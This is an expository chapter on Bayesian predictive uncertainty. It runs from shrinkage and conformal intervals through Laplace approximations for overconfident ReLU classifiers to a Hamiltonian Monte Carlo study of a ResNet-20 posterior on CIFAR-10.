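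This is the prediction version of Charles Stein's discovery that, in three or more dimensions, shrinking the sample average towards a fixed point gives a better estimate of the mean. Noise pushes an estimate outwards, since the average of ‖x‖² is ‖μ‖² + p × v_x, and the flat prior does not correct for this. With ten components and one measurement, the plug-in has a risk of 5 and the flat prior's predictive has a risk of 3.47. If μ is zero, the harmonic prior's predictive has a risk of 0.69, the same as the flat prior's in two dimensions. George, Liang and Xu (2012) show in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* that this gain falls rapidly towards zero as μ moves away from the origin. The prior can be centred on any point, so the choice of prior determines which values of μ benefit most.

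Brown and colleagues also proved that, for this normal problem under log loss, every admissible method is a Bayes rule for some prior, possibly one with infinite total area like the flat prior. A plug-in MLE is therefore never the best method here, but the theorem doesn't determine which prior to use instead.

Whether the best prediction is wider than a plug-in depends on the loss. The KL divergence that goes with log loss averages over outcomes from the true distribution, so a prediction scores badly if it gives little probability to something that happens. The reversed divergence averages over outcomes from the prediction, so it penalises probability placed where the true distribution has little. For a normal mean with known noise, Marchand and Sadeghkhani show that the best prediction under reversed KL loss is a plug-in that uses the posterior mean as the estimate and adds no width. Forecasts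 are judged against real outcomes, so log loss is usually the relevant score, but an algorithm that minimises the reversed divergence need not reproduce the wider predictive distribution.

### What happens as data grow

With enough data, the prior usually stops mattering. According to the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the posterior of a well-behaved model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a normal distribution centred on the MLE with variance 1/(nI). Here n is the number of observations, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the expected log likelihood curves around the true parameter value. The MLE has about the same variance across repeated samples, so an interval with 95% of the posterior probability contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For the coin with 80 heads in 100 tosses, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.04, which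 matches the exact posterior.

The theorem needs several conditions, including that the model is right (a later section deals with wrong models) and that the truth lies in the interior of the parameter space. The second condition fails for a coin that always lands heads, so its posterior piles up against θ = 1 as the number of tosses grows and never looks like a bell curve.

The number of parameters d must also be small compared with the number of examples n. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) proves that for a broad family of regression models it is enough for n to be much larger than d², apart from a factor that depends on the model. Earlier proofs required n to be much larger than d³. For logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, the model-dependent factor is a constant. In that case, the condition calls for far more than a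 million examples for a model with 1,000 parameters, and far more than a trillion for one with a million parameters.

With infinitely many parameters, the theorem can fail. Nickl (2014), in a *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, recounts David Freedman's example, in which a signal with infinitely many components has a Gaussian prior and is observed with noise. The posterior's spread around its mean doesn't match the spread of that mean around the true signal, even when the signal is smoother than the prior assumes. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) points out that a posterior can concentrate on the truth and still give intervals with the wrong coverage.

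Neural networks violate a more basic condition, that only one parameter setting gives the true distribution. Consider a tiny network with output a × tanh(bx), and suppose the true output is zero everywhere. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly. These settings form a cross in the plane, and no single bell curve approximates a posterior concentrated on a cross. Statisticians call such models singular. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) gives the limiting form of their posteriors, a mixture of non-Gaussian pieces, and plots it for a tanh network with two parameters.

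Even where the theorem holds, plug-in intervals can stay too narrow however much data there is. Suppose we toss a coin n times and then predict the number of heads in the next n tosses. That number has variance nθ(1 − θ) from chance alone, and the error in the estimate of θ, multiplied by n tosses, adds the same amount again. The plug-in interval leaves out this second half, so for large n a nominal 95% interval covers about 83%, the same as when a mean is estimated from a single measurement. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) proves that the coverage of plug-in intervals also stays wrong in a similar problem, where the failures so far in a group of products are used to predict how many of the rest will fail.

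### Fitting a line

In regression, uncertainty about the parameters affects predictions more at some inputs than at others. Suppose the inputs are x = −1, 0 and 1, with one outcome for each, and the model is a line y = a + bx plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The prior on a and b is flat. The least-squares line is then both the MLE and the MAP estimate, and the plug-in prediction at any x is a normal distribution centered on that line with standard deviation 1.

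The posterior for a has variance 1/3, as for the mean of three measurements. The posterior for b has variance 1/(1 + 0 + 1) = 1/2, and because the inputs are centred on zero the two are independent. The height of the line at x therefore has variance 1/3 + x²/2, and adding the noise gives

predictive variance at x = 1 + 1/3 + x²/2

In the predictive variance at x, the 1 is aleatoric and the 1/3 + x²/2 is epistemic. Aitchison's result applies at each x separately, with v_x = 1/3 + x²/2 and v_y = 1.

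| Input x | Plug-in standard deviation | Posterior predictive standard deviation | Coverage of the plug-in 95% interval | Plug-in risk | Posterior predictive risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 91% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.35 | 85% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.83 | 72% | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.72 | 40% | 6.42 | 1.31 |

Near the data, the plug-in is only slightly overconfident. At x = 5, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the line's height, and the plug-in's 95% interval misses more than half the time. Inflating the plug-in's noise by a constant could fix it for a single mean but not for a line, because the right inflation depends on x.

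Under the posterior predictive, the outcomes are correlated because they depend on the same uncertain slope, just as repeated tosses of one coin depend on the same uncertain bias. The correlation between the outcomes at x = 5 and x = 6 is 0.94, compared with zero under the plug-in.

Posterior predictive intervals for the line contain a new outcome 95% of the time at every x and for every true line, as long as the relation is straight and the noise is normal with the stated size. Their widths depend only on where the inputs are, not on the outcomes, so the figure of 3.72 at x = 5 would be the same if the true relation were a curve, and could then be far too small.

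A known noise level also makes the plug-in look better than it usually is. If the noise has to be estimated from the same three points, maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared residuals by 3, although the two fitted parameters leave only one degree of freedom. The plug-in 95% interval then contains a new observation only 49% of the time at x = 0 and 19% at x = 5. A flat prior on the logarithm of the noise level, together with the flat prior on the line, replaces the bell curve with a much heavier-tailed t-distribution and restores the coverage to exactly 95%. The intervals are very wide, with a multiplier of 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, but three points don't justify anything narrower. Tian and colleagues report that Bayesian intervals with uninformative priors have coverage close to the stated level in many other models.

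### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives coverage without a posterior or a noise model. In its simplest version, one fits any model to part of the data and computes the absolute errors of its predictions on a held-out part. With 19 held-out examples, the 95% interval for a new input is the model's prediction plus or minus the largest of the 19 errors. If the held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new example's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It is therefore the largest, and the new example falls outside the interval, one time in twenty. With fewer than 19 held-out examples, a 95% interval has to be infinitely wide, so the method can't give a useful interval for the line fitted to three points.

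The proof doesn't use the model, so the coverage is right even if the model is poor, and a better model only makes the intervals shorter. *Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes the method as a way to make any point estimator more useful with almost no extra work.

The guarantee is an average over new examples and over held-out sets. With 19 held-out errors, one set in twenty gives a true coverage below about 85%. The average over new examples can also hide large differences between groups, because the interval has the same width everywhere. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of patients and 3 for the other 10%. With plenty of held-out data, the 95% interval is about ±2.5, which covers 99% of the first group and only 60% of the second.

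*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives procedures that guarantee coverage within a large region of inputs chosen in advance. Without further assumptions, no procedure can guarantee coverage at each individual input unless its intervals are useless, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) also notes. The posterior predictive for the line has the right coverage at each x, but only under the assumptions about the line and the noise.

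One can combine the two by dividing each held-out error by the posterior predictive standard deviation at its input, then scaling the interval by the standard deviation at the new input. The intervals then widen where the posterior is uncertain, and the average guarantee still holds if the posterior is wrong. But the guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, and an example at x = 5 is not if their inputs lie between −1 and 1. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the resulting loss of coverage by how much the distribution of the errors changes when the new example swaps places with a held-out one. At x = 5 that change may be so large that the bound is useless, and the width of the interval then depends entirely on the assumption that the line continues.

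## Classifiers that grow more confident far from their data

The plug-in prediction for the fitted line was equally wide at every input, however far from the data. A classifier's plug-in prediction is worse, because it becomes more certain as the input moves away. Logistic regression, the standard model for telling two classes apart, is enough to show this. In its simplest form it multiplies the input x by a weight w to get a score, and turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)):

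p(class 1 | x, w) = σ(wx)

A score of zero gives one half, and a large positive score gives a probability close to 1.

### Classes that a line separates

Suppose there are six training examples, three from class 0 at x = −1 and three from class 1 at x = 1. Any positive weight w classifies all six correctly. The model gives each example's label probability σ(w), so the likelihood is σ(w)⁶. This keeps rising towards 1 as w grows, so there is no finite maximum likelihood estimate. Gradient descent increases w indefinitely, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and the final weight depends on when training stops. In the limit, the model assigns probability 1 to class 1 for every input above zero, based on only six examples.

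*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves a general version. Whenever a line or plane separates the classes, the length of the weight vector grows without limit, but its direction converges to that of the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Training therefore settles on a sensible boundary while confidence keeps rising, much as Guo and colleagues saw late in the training of deep networks.

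A prior stops the growth. With a Gaussian prior on w that has mean zero and variance 2.8, minus the log posterior is, up to a constant,

L(w) = −6 log σ(w) + w² / (2 × 2.8)

The negative log posterior is lowest at w = 2.0, where 6(1 − σ(w)) = w/2.8. This MAP estimate gives class 1 a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 at x = 1, which seems reasonable. At x = 10, it gives σ(20), which differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. If an example at x = 10 turned out to belong to class 0, the log loss would be 20. Any nonzero weight has this problem, though with a smaller weight it appears farther from the data. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because the score divided by a constant still grows without limit.

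### The Laplace approximation

Weights other than the MAP estimate are also fairly probable. A weight of 1 has 56% of the peak posterior density, and a weight of 3 has 66%. The average over this posterior has no exact formula.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. Its name comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose method for approximating integrals dates from 1774, as *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recounts. One first finds the MAP estimate θ̂ by ordinary training. Then one measures how sharply L, minus the log posterior, curves there. The slope at the peak is zero, so the first term in the expansion of L that depends on θ is the quadratic one:

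L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ̂. Since the posterior is proportional to e^(−L), this quadratic makes it a Gaussian:

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ̂, H⁻¹)

The sharper the peak, the smaller the variance. In the example, the six training points contribute 6 × σ(2)(1 − σ(2)) = 0.63 to the curvature and the prior contributes 1/2.8 = 0.36, for a total of 0.99. The posterior is therefore approximately a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/0.99 ≈ 1.

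### Averaging the sigmoid

The score wx is then also Gaussian, with mean m = 2x and variance v = x². In 1992, David MacKay argued in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* that a classifier should output the average over the posterior, and he demonstrated a simple approximation to it:

average of σ(score) ≈ σ( m / √(1 + (π/8) v) )

The formula comes from approximating the sigmoid σ(a) with Φ(√(π/8) a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The two functions have the same slope at zero and stay close elsewhere. Φ(√(π/8) a) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is less than √(π/8) a. If a is Gaussian with variance v, then Z − √(π/8) a is also Gaussian, with variance 1 + (π/8)v, so the average of Φ(√(π/8) a) over a is again a value of Φ. Approximating that value with a sigmoid gives the formula.

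| Input x | MAP estimate | MacKay's formula | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.991 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 | 0.992 |

The averaged confidence levels off because the variance grows in proportion to x², as fast as the squared score. Once x is large, the 1 under the square root hardly matters, and the divided score approaches 2/√(π/8) = 3.19. When x is very large, σ(wx) is almost 1 if w is positive and almost 0 if w is negative, so the average approaches the posterior probability that w is positive and never exceeds it.

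The last column, computed by numerical integration, shows that the approximation is underconfident here. The Gaussian puts 2.3% of its probability on negative weights, but the exact posterior is skewed and puts only 0.8% there. At x = 1, the MAP estimate is closer to the exact average than MacKay's formula is. The gain from averaging appears at x = 10, where the exact probability of class 0 is about 1%.

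Dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so with two classes the averaged classifier predicts the same class as the MAP estimate. With more classes, each score has its own variance, so dividing can change the ranking of the scores.

### Neural networks far from their data

A neural network classifier ends in the same kind of model. Its earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the features, and its last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. Between layers, many networks apply the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the scores are linear functions of the input. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't re-enter one that it has left. A straight path outward from the origin must therefore end up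 in a region that extends to infinity, where the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to distance.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this argument to prove that the probability of one class tends to 1 along almost every direction, as long as no two classes have scores with identical slopes. They also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on house numbers or photographs.

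The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But when Hein and his coauthors moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of the noise images. Overconfidence was milder on real images from outside the training classes. A network trained on ten kinds of photographs was 80% confident on average on images of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test set.

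Other kinds of classifier can become less confident far from their data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so all classes become equally probable. Hein and colleagues also changed the training of ReLU networks to penalise confidence on noise images and on the nearby inputs where confidence was highest. This cut the average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%, with no increase in test error. But the result is still a point estimate of a ReLU network, and its confidence still tends to 1 far from the data. For the network trained on photographs in 100 classes, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence stayed at 9.9.

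### A posterior over the last layer

A network with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, far too many to store. The last-layer Laplace approximation avoids this by keeping the earlier layers at their trained values and putting a Gaussian only on the last layer's weights. This is Bayesian logistic regression with the learned features as inputs, and it doesn't require retraining the network.

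Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that it is enough to keep the confidence of a two-class network away from 1. Let μ be the vector of last-layer weights, φ the vector of features and λ the smallest variance that the Gaussian gives the weights in any direction. The score is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖, and its variance is at least λ‖φ‖². In MacKay's formula the length of φ then cancels:

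|m| / √(1 + (π/8) v) ≤ ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ)

For the single weight with mean 2 and variance 1, the right-hand side is 3.19, as found earlier. A Gaussian over the weights in all layers gives a similar bound if we replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights.

They also tested networks with more than two classes, which the theorem doesn't cover. The table gives average confidence, in percent, on noise images scaled by 2,000. An ideal classifier would have 10% confidence with ten classes and 1% with a hundred.

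| Training images | MAP | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.6 |
| House numbers (10 classes) | 98.7 | 98.4 | 27.5 | 62.4 |
| Photographs (10 classes) | 98.7 | 98.4 | 17.4 | 61.8 |
| Photographs (100 classes) | 99.5 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 37.1 |

Last-layer Laplace was best on three of the four, and made almost no difference on digits.

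These results depend on the prior variance chosen. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence falls as the prior variance rises, and returns to the MAP value as the variance shrinks to zero. They picked a variance that gave good predictions on held-out images while keeping predictions uncertain on random noise. So the Laplace posterior, unlike the MAP estimate and temperature scaling, was tuned on the kind of input used in the test.

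Averaging also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from a mean of 99.9% to 79.4% for a pair of easily confused digits. Since averaging doesn't change a two-class network's answers, accuracy was the same in both cases, and at most one of these figures can match it.

### When the bound is close to 1

The theorem guarantees only that confidence far from the data stays below some number less than 1. If λ is small, that number can be very close to 1. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.01, which a large training set could produce, the limit in MacKay's formula is about 10⁻¹⁴ below 1. This happens because plentiful data near the origin determine the slope of the score very precisely, and the model assumes the slope is the same at any distance.

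The theorem also holds for any Gaussian over the weights, whether or not it resembles the posterior. The theorem explains why averaging limits confidence, but it can't show that the resulting confidence is right. The paper's claim that being "a bit Bayesian" is enough for calibrated uncertainty is therefore stronger than what the theorem proves.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, attributes the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU features. The variance grows with the square of distance when there are finitely many features, but with the cube when there are infinitely many spread over the whole input space. In the infinite case, the divided score shrinks to zero as distance grows, so all classes become equally probable. One can add the extra variance to a trained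 network. In the one-weight example, adding a variance of 0.1 × |x|³ barely changes the averaged prediction at x = 1, from 0.845 to 0.842, but lowers it from 0.96 to 0.72 at x = 100. The extra variance comes from a prior, not from the training data, so its size is a judgement about how far from the data to trust the learned pattern.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

An input can also be unfamiliar because it lies between two groups of training examples. A Gaussian approximation can give higher uncertainty there only if it keeps the correlations between weights.

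A model with two ReLU features shows why. Let the output be

f(x) = w₁ max(0, x + 1) + w₂ max(0, x)

so that f(0) = w₁ and f(1) = 2w₁ + w₂. The output at x = −1 is always zero. Suppose that data at x = 1 fix the output there but nothing has been observed at x = 0. The posterior should then allow many values of w₁, with w₂ compensating for each. A common way to save memory is to keep only the diagonal of the Hessian, which makes the weights independent. The variance at x = 1 is then four times that of w₁ plus that of w₂, so the variance at x = 0 can be at most a quarter of it. The approximation must either be confident in the gap or uncertain where there are data.

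In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved a limit on the uncertainty of networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and independent Gaussian weights. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a third point between them is closer to the origin than either, the output variance at the third point can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. Reference calculations using sampling and the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network showed higher uncertainty in the gap, so the independent Gaussian approximation was at fault, not the model. The theorem doesn't apply to networks with two or more hidden layers, but fitting such approximations to them can still give similar overconfidence.

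A Gaussian approximation with a full covariance matrix can do much better than a point estimate. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Li and colleagues removed the middle third of several regression datasets along one input at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the removed part. On two datasets, the MAP estimate's test log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats lower than that of a Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix. The networks were small, with 50 units in each hidden layer, and used smooth tanh activations because ReLUs caused trouble.

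The predictions also needed the linear approximation of the network. When Foong and colleagues drew weights from the Laplace Gaussian and ran the original network with them, the fit was so poor that the error bars filled the whole plot. A Gaussian can extend into weight settings that are inconsistent with the data, and the linearised network is less sensitive to those settings.

### What one trained network can represent

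The full covariance takes too much computation and memory for large networks, so practical versions simplify it. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) compared many of them and released a software library. Its recommended default is a last-layer approximation with Kronecker factoring, which describes the curvature with two small matrices instead of one huge one. It performed much better than a diagonal approximation. For already trained networks, applying the approximation to only the last layer usually worked better than applying it to all the weights, which tended to underfit.

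Laplace took almost no more computation than a single network, whereas a deep ensemble took several times as much. On data from new hospitals, regions or groups of users, Laplace was much better calibrated than the MAP estimate and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling and deep ensembles. It was less useful for recognising unfamiliar images. For networks trained on the ten-class photographs, it reduced average confidence on such images from 76% to 69%. But the probability that a random familiar image would get a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one rose only from 92.1% to 92.2%, so much of the effect was a general lowering of confidence. With a deep ensemble, this probability was 94.0%.

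The last-layer version assumes a single Gaussian peak and ignores uncertainty about the features, two limitations that Gillis and Trappenberg list in their review. To test how much the second one matters, Joseph Wilson and colleagues linearised trained networks in all their weights or only in the last layer and compared the resulting posteriors in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026). The last-layer version had the lower log loss on seven of nine regression datasets, though often by less than the variation between runs. On image classification, neither was consistently better. For GPT-2, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews, the last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55, used 21 GB of memory instead of 71, and was about as good at separating correct answers from mistakes.

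Wilson and colleagues suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves, but their comparison supports a narrower conclusion. Both posteriors they compare describe small changes to one trained network and leave out the different features that another training run might have learned. Deep ensembles include some of these features, and they performed best on the image tasks where it was feasible to run them.

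Laplace methods need little computation, which has made them attractive where retraining is impractical. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a detector for self-driving cars, where a model can't be changed once it has passed its safety tests. The detector describes each object by nine numbers for its position, size, heading and velocity. The usual linearised calculation needs a backward pass for every number, or 900 passes for 100 objects. Zhang and colleagues instead perturb the weights slightly in random directions drawn from the Laplace posterior and measure how the outputs change. The number of passes then doesn't depend on the number of objects, and the detector's predictions don't change.

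*CLAPS* (2025) uses a last-layer Laplace posterior to scale conformal prediction intervals, much like the combination suggested for the fitted line. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) applies the same kind of posterior to a network that estimates the ability of language models and the difficulty of test questions from benchmark results. It treats the questions as known when computing uncertainty about a model's ability, and vice versa, so each posterior still depends on plug-in estimates of the other quantity. Researchers have also put Laplace posteriors on the small sets of weights added to fine-tune language models.

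One way to address the limitation of a single peak is to fit a Gaussian around each of several independently trained networks and average over them. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that this takes only a little more computation than an ordinary ensemble, though an ensemble already multiplies the computation needed for training. Daxberger and colleagues think that a single peak may limit predictions less than expected, because even nearby weight settings can correspond to quite different functions. Sampling methods can be used to check this, since they can in principle move between peaks.

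## An image classifier whose posterior was sampled

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around one trained network, while sampling makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. Sampling produces a list of weight settings in which each region appears in proportion to its posterior probability, and the average of their predictions estimates the posterior predictive. Such settings cannot be drawn directly for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, but one can build a chain that moves from setting to setting and, in the long run, visits each region in that proportion. The chain needs only ratios of posterior densities, in which the normalising constant p(D) cancels.

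### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The simplest chain proposes a random change to the weights and compares the posterior density before and after. With many weights, almost any sizeable random change makes the fit much worse, so the chain can only creep. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to travel further. It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape, whose height is minus the log posterior, so that probable settings lie in the valleys. Each round starts with a random push r, drawn from a standard normal distribution for every weight. The particle's total energy is its height plus its energy of motion:

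H(θ, r) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ) + ½‖r‖²

The algorithm then simulates the motion in many small steps of size Δ. Each step changes the push by half a step, moves the weights, and changes the push by another half step:

r ← r + (Δ/2) ∇ log [p(D | θ) p(θ)]

θ ← θ + Δ r

r ← r + (Δ/2) ∇ log [p(D | θ) p(θ)]

A frictionless particle keeps the same total energy H, but the small steps only approximate its path, so H can change. The algorithm therefore accepts the end point with probability min(1, e^(H_start − H_end)) and otherwise returns to where it started. With this correction, the long-run distribution of the chain is exactly the posterior.

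A single weight shows why the method explores the posterior well. If the weight's posterior is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation α, the particle oscillates with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position is α times the initial push. Because the push was random, the new position is a draw from the posterior that is independent of the old position. A real network's posterior is more complicated, but long paths still make successive samples less alike. They take a lot of computation, because every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set.

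### Three cheaper approximations

Stochastic-gradient sampling estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training examples and leaves out the accept-or-reject step. Its basic version, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes a step of size ε up the log posterior and adds noise:

θ ← θ + (ε/2) × estimated gradient + normal noise with variance ε

Without the noise, this would be ordinary training, and the chain would settle at a peak. The shortcuts make the samples too spread out. If one weight has a standard normal posterior and the batch gradient has an error of variance s², the chain settles into a distribution with variance (1 + εs²/4)/(1 − ε/4) instead of 1. For s² = 100, that is 3.6 at ε = 0.1 and 1.25 at ε = 0.01. Smaller steps make the samples more accurate, but the chain explores more slowly. In practice, one chain captures a blurred version of the region around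 its starting point, and some variants periodically lengthen the steps so that the chain can reach other regions.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions q, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and widths to maximise

average over q of log p(D | θ) − KL(q ‖ prior)

This is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from q to the posterior, so q usually fits only one peak of the posterior and is too narrow. If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with correlation 0.9, the best pair of independent Gaussians gives each weight 19% of its true variance.

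A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights. It captures the positions of several peaks of the posterior, but not their widths or their shares of the probability. When there is only one peak, it captures no uncertainty. Every training run of the one-weight classifier with the Gaussian prior ends at w = 2, so an ensemble of a thousand copies makes the same predictions as the MAP estimate.

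### The reference experiment of 2021

None of these approximations shows what the posterior itself would predict. To find out, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC for *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), at a scale they never proposed for practical use. Their coauthor Wilson is the advocate of averaging cited in earlier sections.

Their main model was ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers and roughly 270,000 weights. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That number divides evenly among the 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) they ran the computation on. The researchers removed batch normalisation, a common layer that makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, so that the likelihood would be a product over images. They also replaced the ReLU with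 a smooth function, which raised the acceptance rate. They did not use data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, because the likelihood is then not clearly defined.

The prior gave each weight a variance of 1/5, or a standard deviation α of 0.447. Most weights had nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior, so the researchers used this α in the quarter-period rule, which sets the path length to πα/2 = 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample needed 70,248 steps. Making the steps fifty times longer cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%. When the researchers kept every proposal anyway, log loss rose from 0.33 to 0.90.

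They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720 sampled networks. Including the discarded samples, they drew 870, each taking 70,248 steps. That required about 61 million gradient computations over the full training set, each equivalent to one epoch, or pass through the data, of ordinary training. By comparison, a single network trained for 500 epochs and a deep ensemble of 50 networks trained for 25,000 in total.

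The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement is the share of images on which a method's top answer matches HMC's. Total variation measures how far a method's predicted probabilities are from HMC's, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows how much difference to expect from sampling alone.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
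|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

In the main comparison, HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood than one trained network, the ensemble, variational inference and SGLD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and IMDB (film reviews to be labelled positive or negative). In a shorter run on IMDB, with 80 samples from one chain, HMC had an accuracy of 86.6%, a log loss of 0.311 and an ECE of 0.029.

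HMC did not have the same advantage on ECE. The single network had the worst ECE on every dataset, and the other methods were close to each other, though variational inference did particularly well on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the single network was very overconfident and the other methods were somewhat underconfident, HMC more so than the ensemble or variational inference. A posterior predictive from the right model and prior is calibrated on average, so the underconfidence suggests that something in this model or prior did not fit the data.

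The single network is a weak baseline here because, without augmentation, it has only 40,960 distinct images to learn from. With augmentation, one ResNet-20 usually reaches about 91%, better than the sampled posterior's 89.6%. The ensemble is a more informative comparison, and HMC beat it by 1.1 percentage points using about 2,400 times the compute. The cyclical sampler in the last row matched HMC's accuracy with about a two-thousandth of the compute of one HMC chain. These results are all for ordinary test images. HMC did badly on deliberately corrupted images, which the next section covers along with whether to sharpen the posterior.

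### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier's confidence can also be used to detect images that belong to none of its classes. The usual score is AUROC, the chance of ranking a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar but show other things, and on SVHN, which contains pictures of house numbers. They listed two specialised detectors for comparison. ODIN adjusts a trained network's output scores and changes the input slightly before measuring the confidence. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each training class.

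| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly better than the ensemble on both sets and about level with ODIN on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were both far ahead of HMC, although house numbers look much less like the training photographs than CIFAR-100 images do. This is consistent with the objection that a posterior represents uncertainty only among the hypotheses in its family. The Mahalanobis detector measures how closely an image's features match those of the training images, so it doesn't rely on disagreement between networks.

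### Why averaging helped

Izmailov and colleagues report that the sampled networks were individually worse classifiers than a network trained in the ordinary way, because HMC samples fit the training data less closely. This is expected in high dimensions, where almost all the probability lies away from the peak of the density. For a Gaussian posterior over d weights, the log density of a typical draw is about d/2 nats below the peak, which is 135,000 nats for 270,000 weights.

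So the gain came from the average. Izmailov and colleagues' explanation starts with the prior. Large weights produce large output scores, so a wide prior on the weights favours very confident classifiers. The network is flexible enough to fit the training images with almost any weights of that size, so the data do little to discourage this confidence. Nearly every network in the posterior may be overconfident, but they are not all confident in the same answer.

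Suppose seven out of ten sampled networks give a label a probability of 0.99 and three give it 0.01. Their average is 0.70. If the label is correct for 70% of images like this one, the average prediction has an expected log loss of 0.61, while the individual networks have a mean expected log loss of 1.94. Averaging probabilities never gives a higher log loss than the mean of the individual log losses, because the logarithm is concave. But averaging doesn't guarantee calibration, which requires the share of networks that choose a label to match how often the label is correct. If the label were correct for 95% of such images, 0.70 would be underconfident.

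The evidence for this account is suggestive but limited. For each of eight test images, Izmailov and colleagues plotted the probability that 100 successive samples gave to the correct label. On some images every sample was confident and right, while on others the probability moved back and forth between near 1 and near 0. The account would also explain why test results hardly changed when the researchers widened the prior, since the individual networks were already as confident as they could be.

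### Spread in weights and spread in predictions

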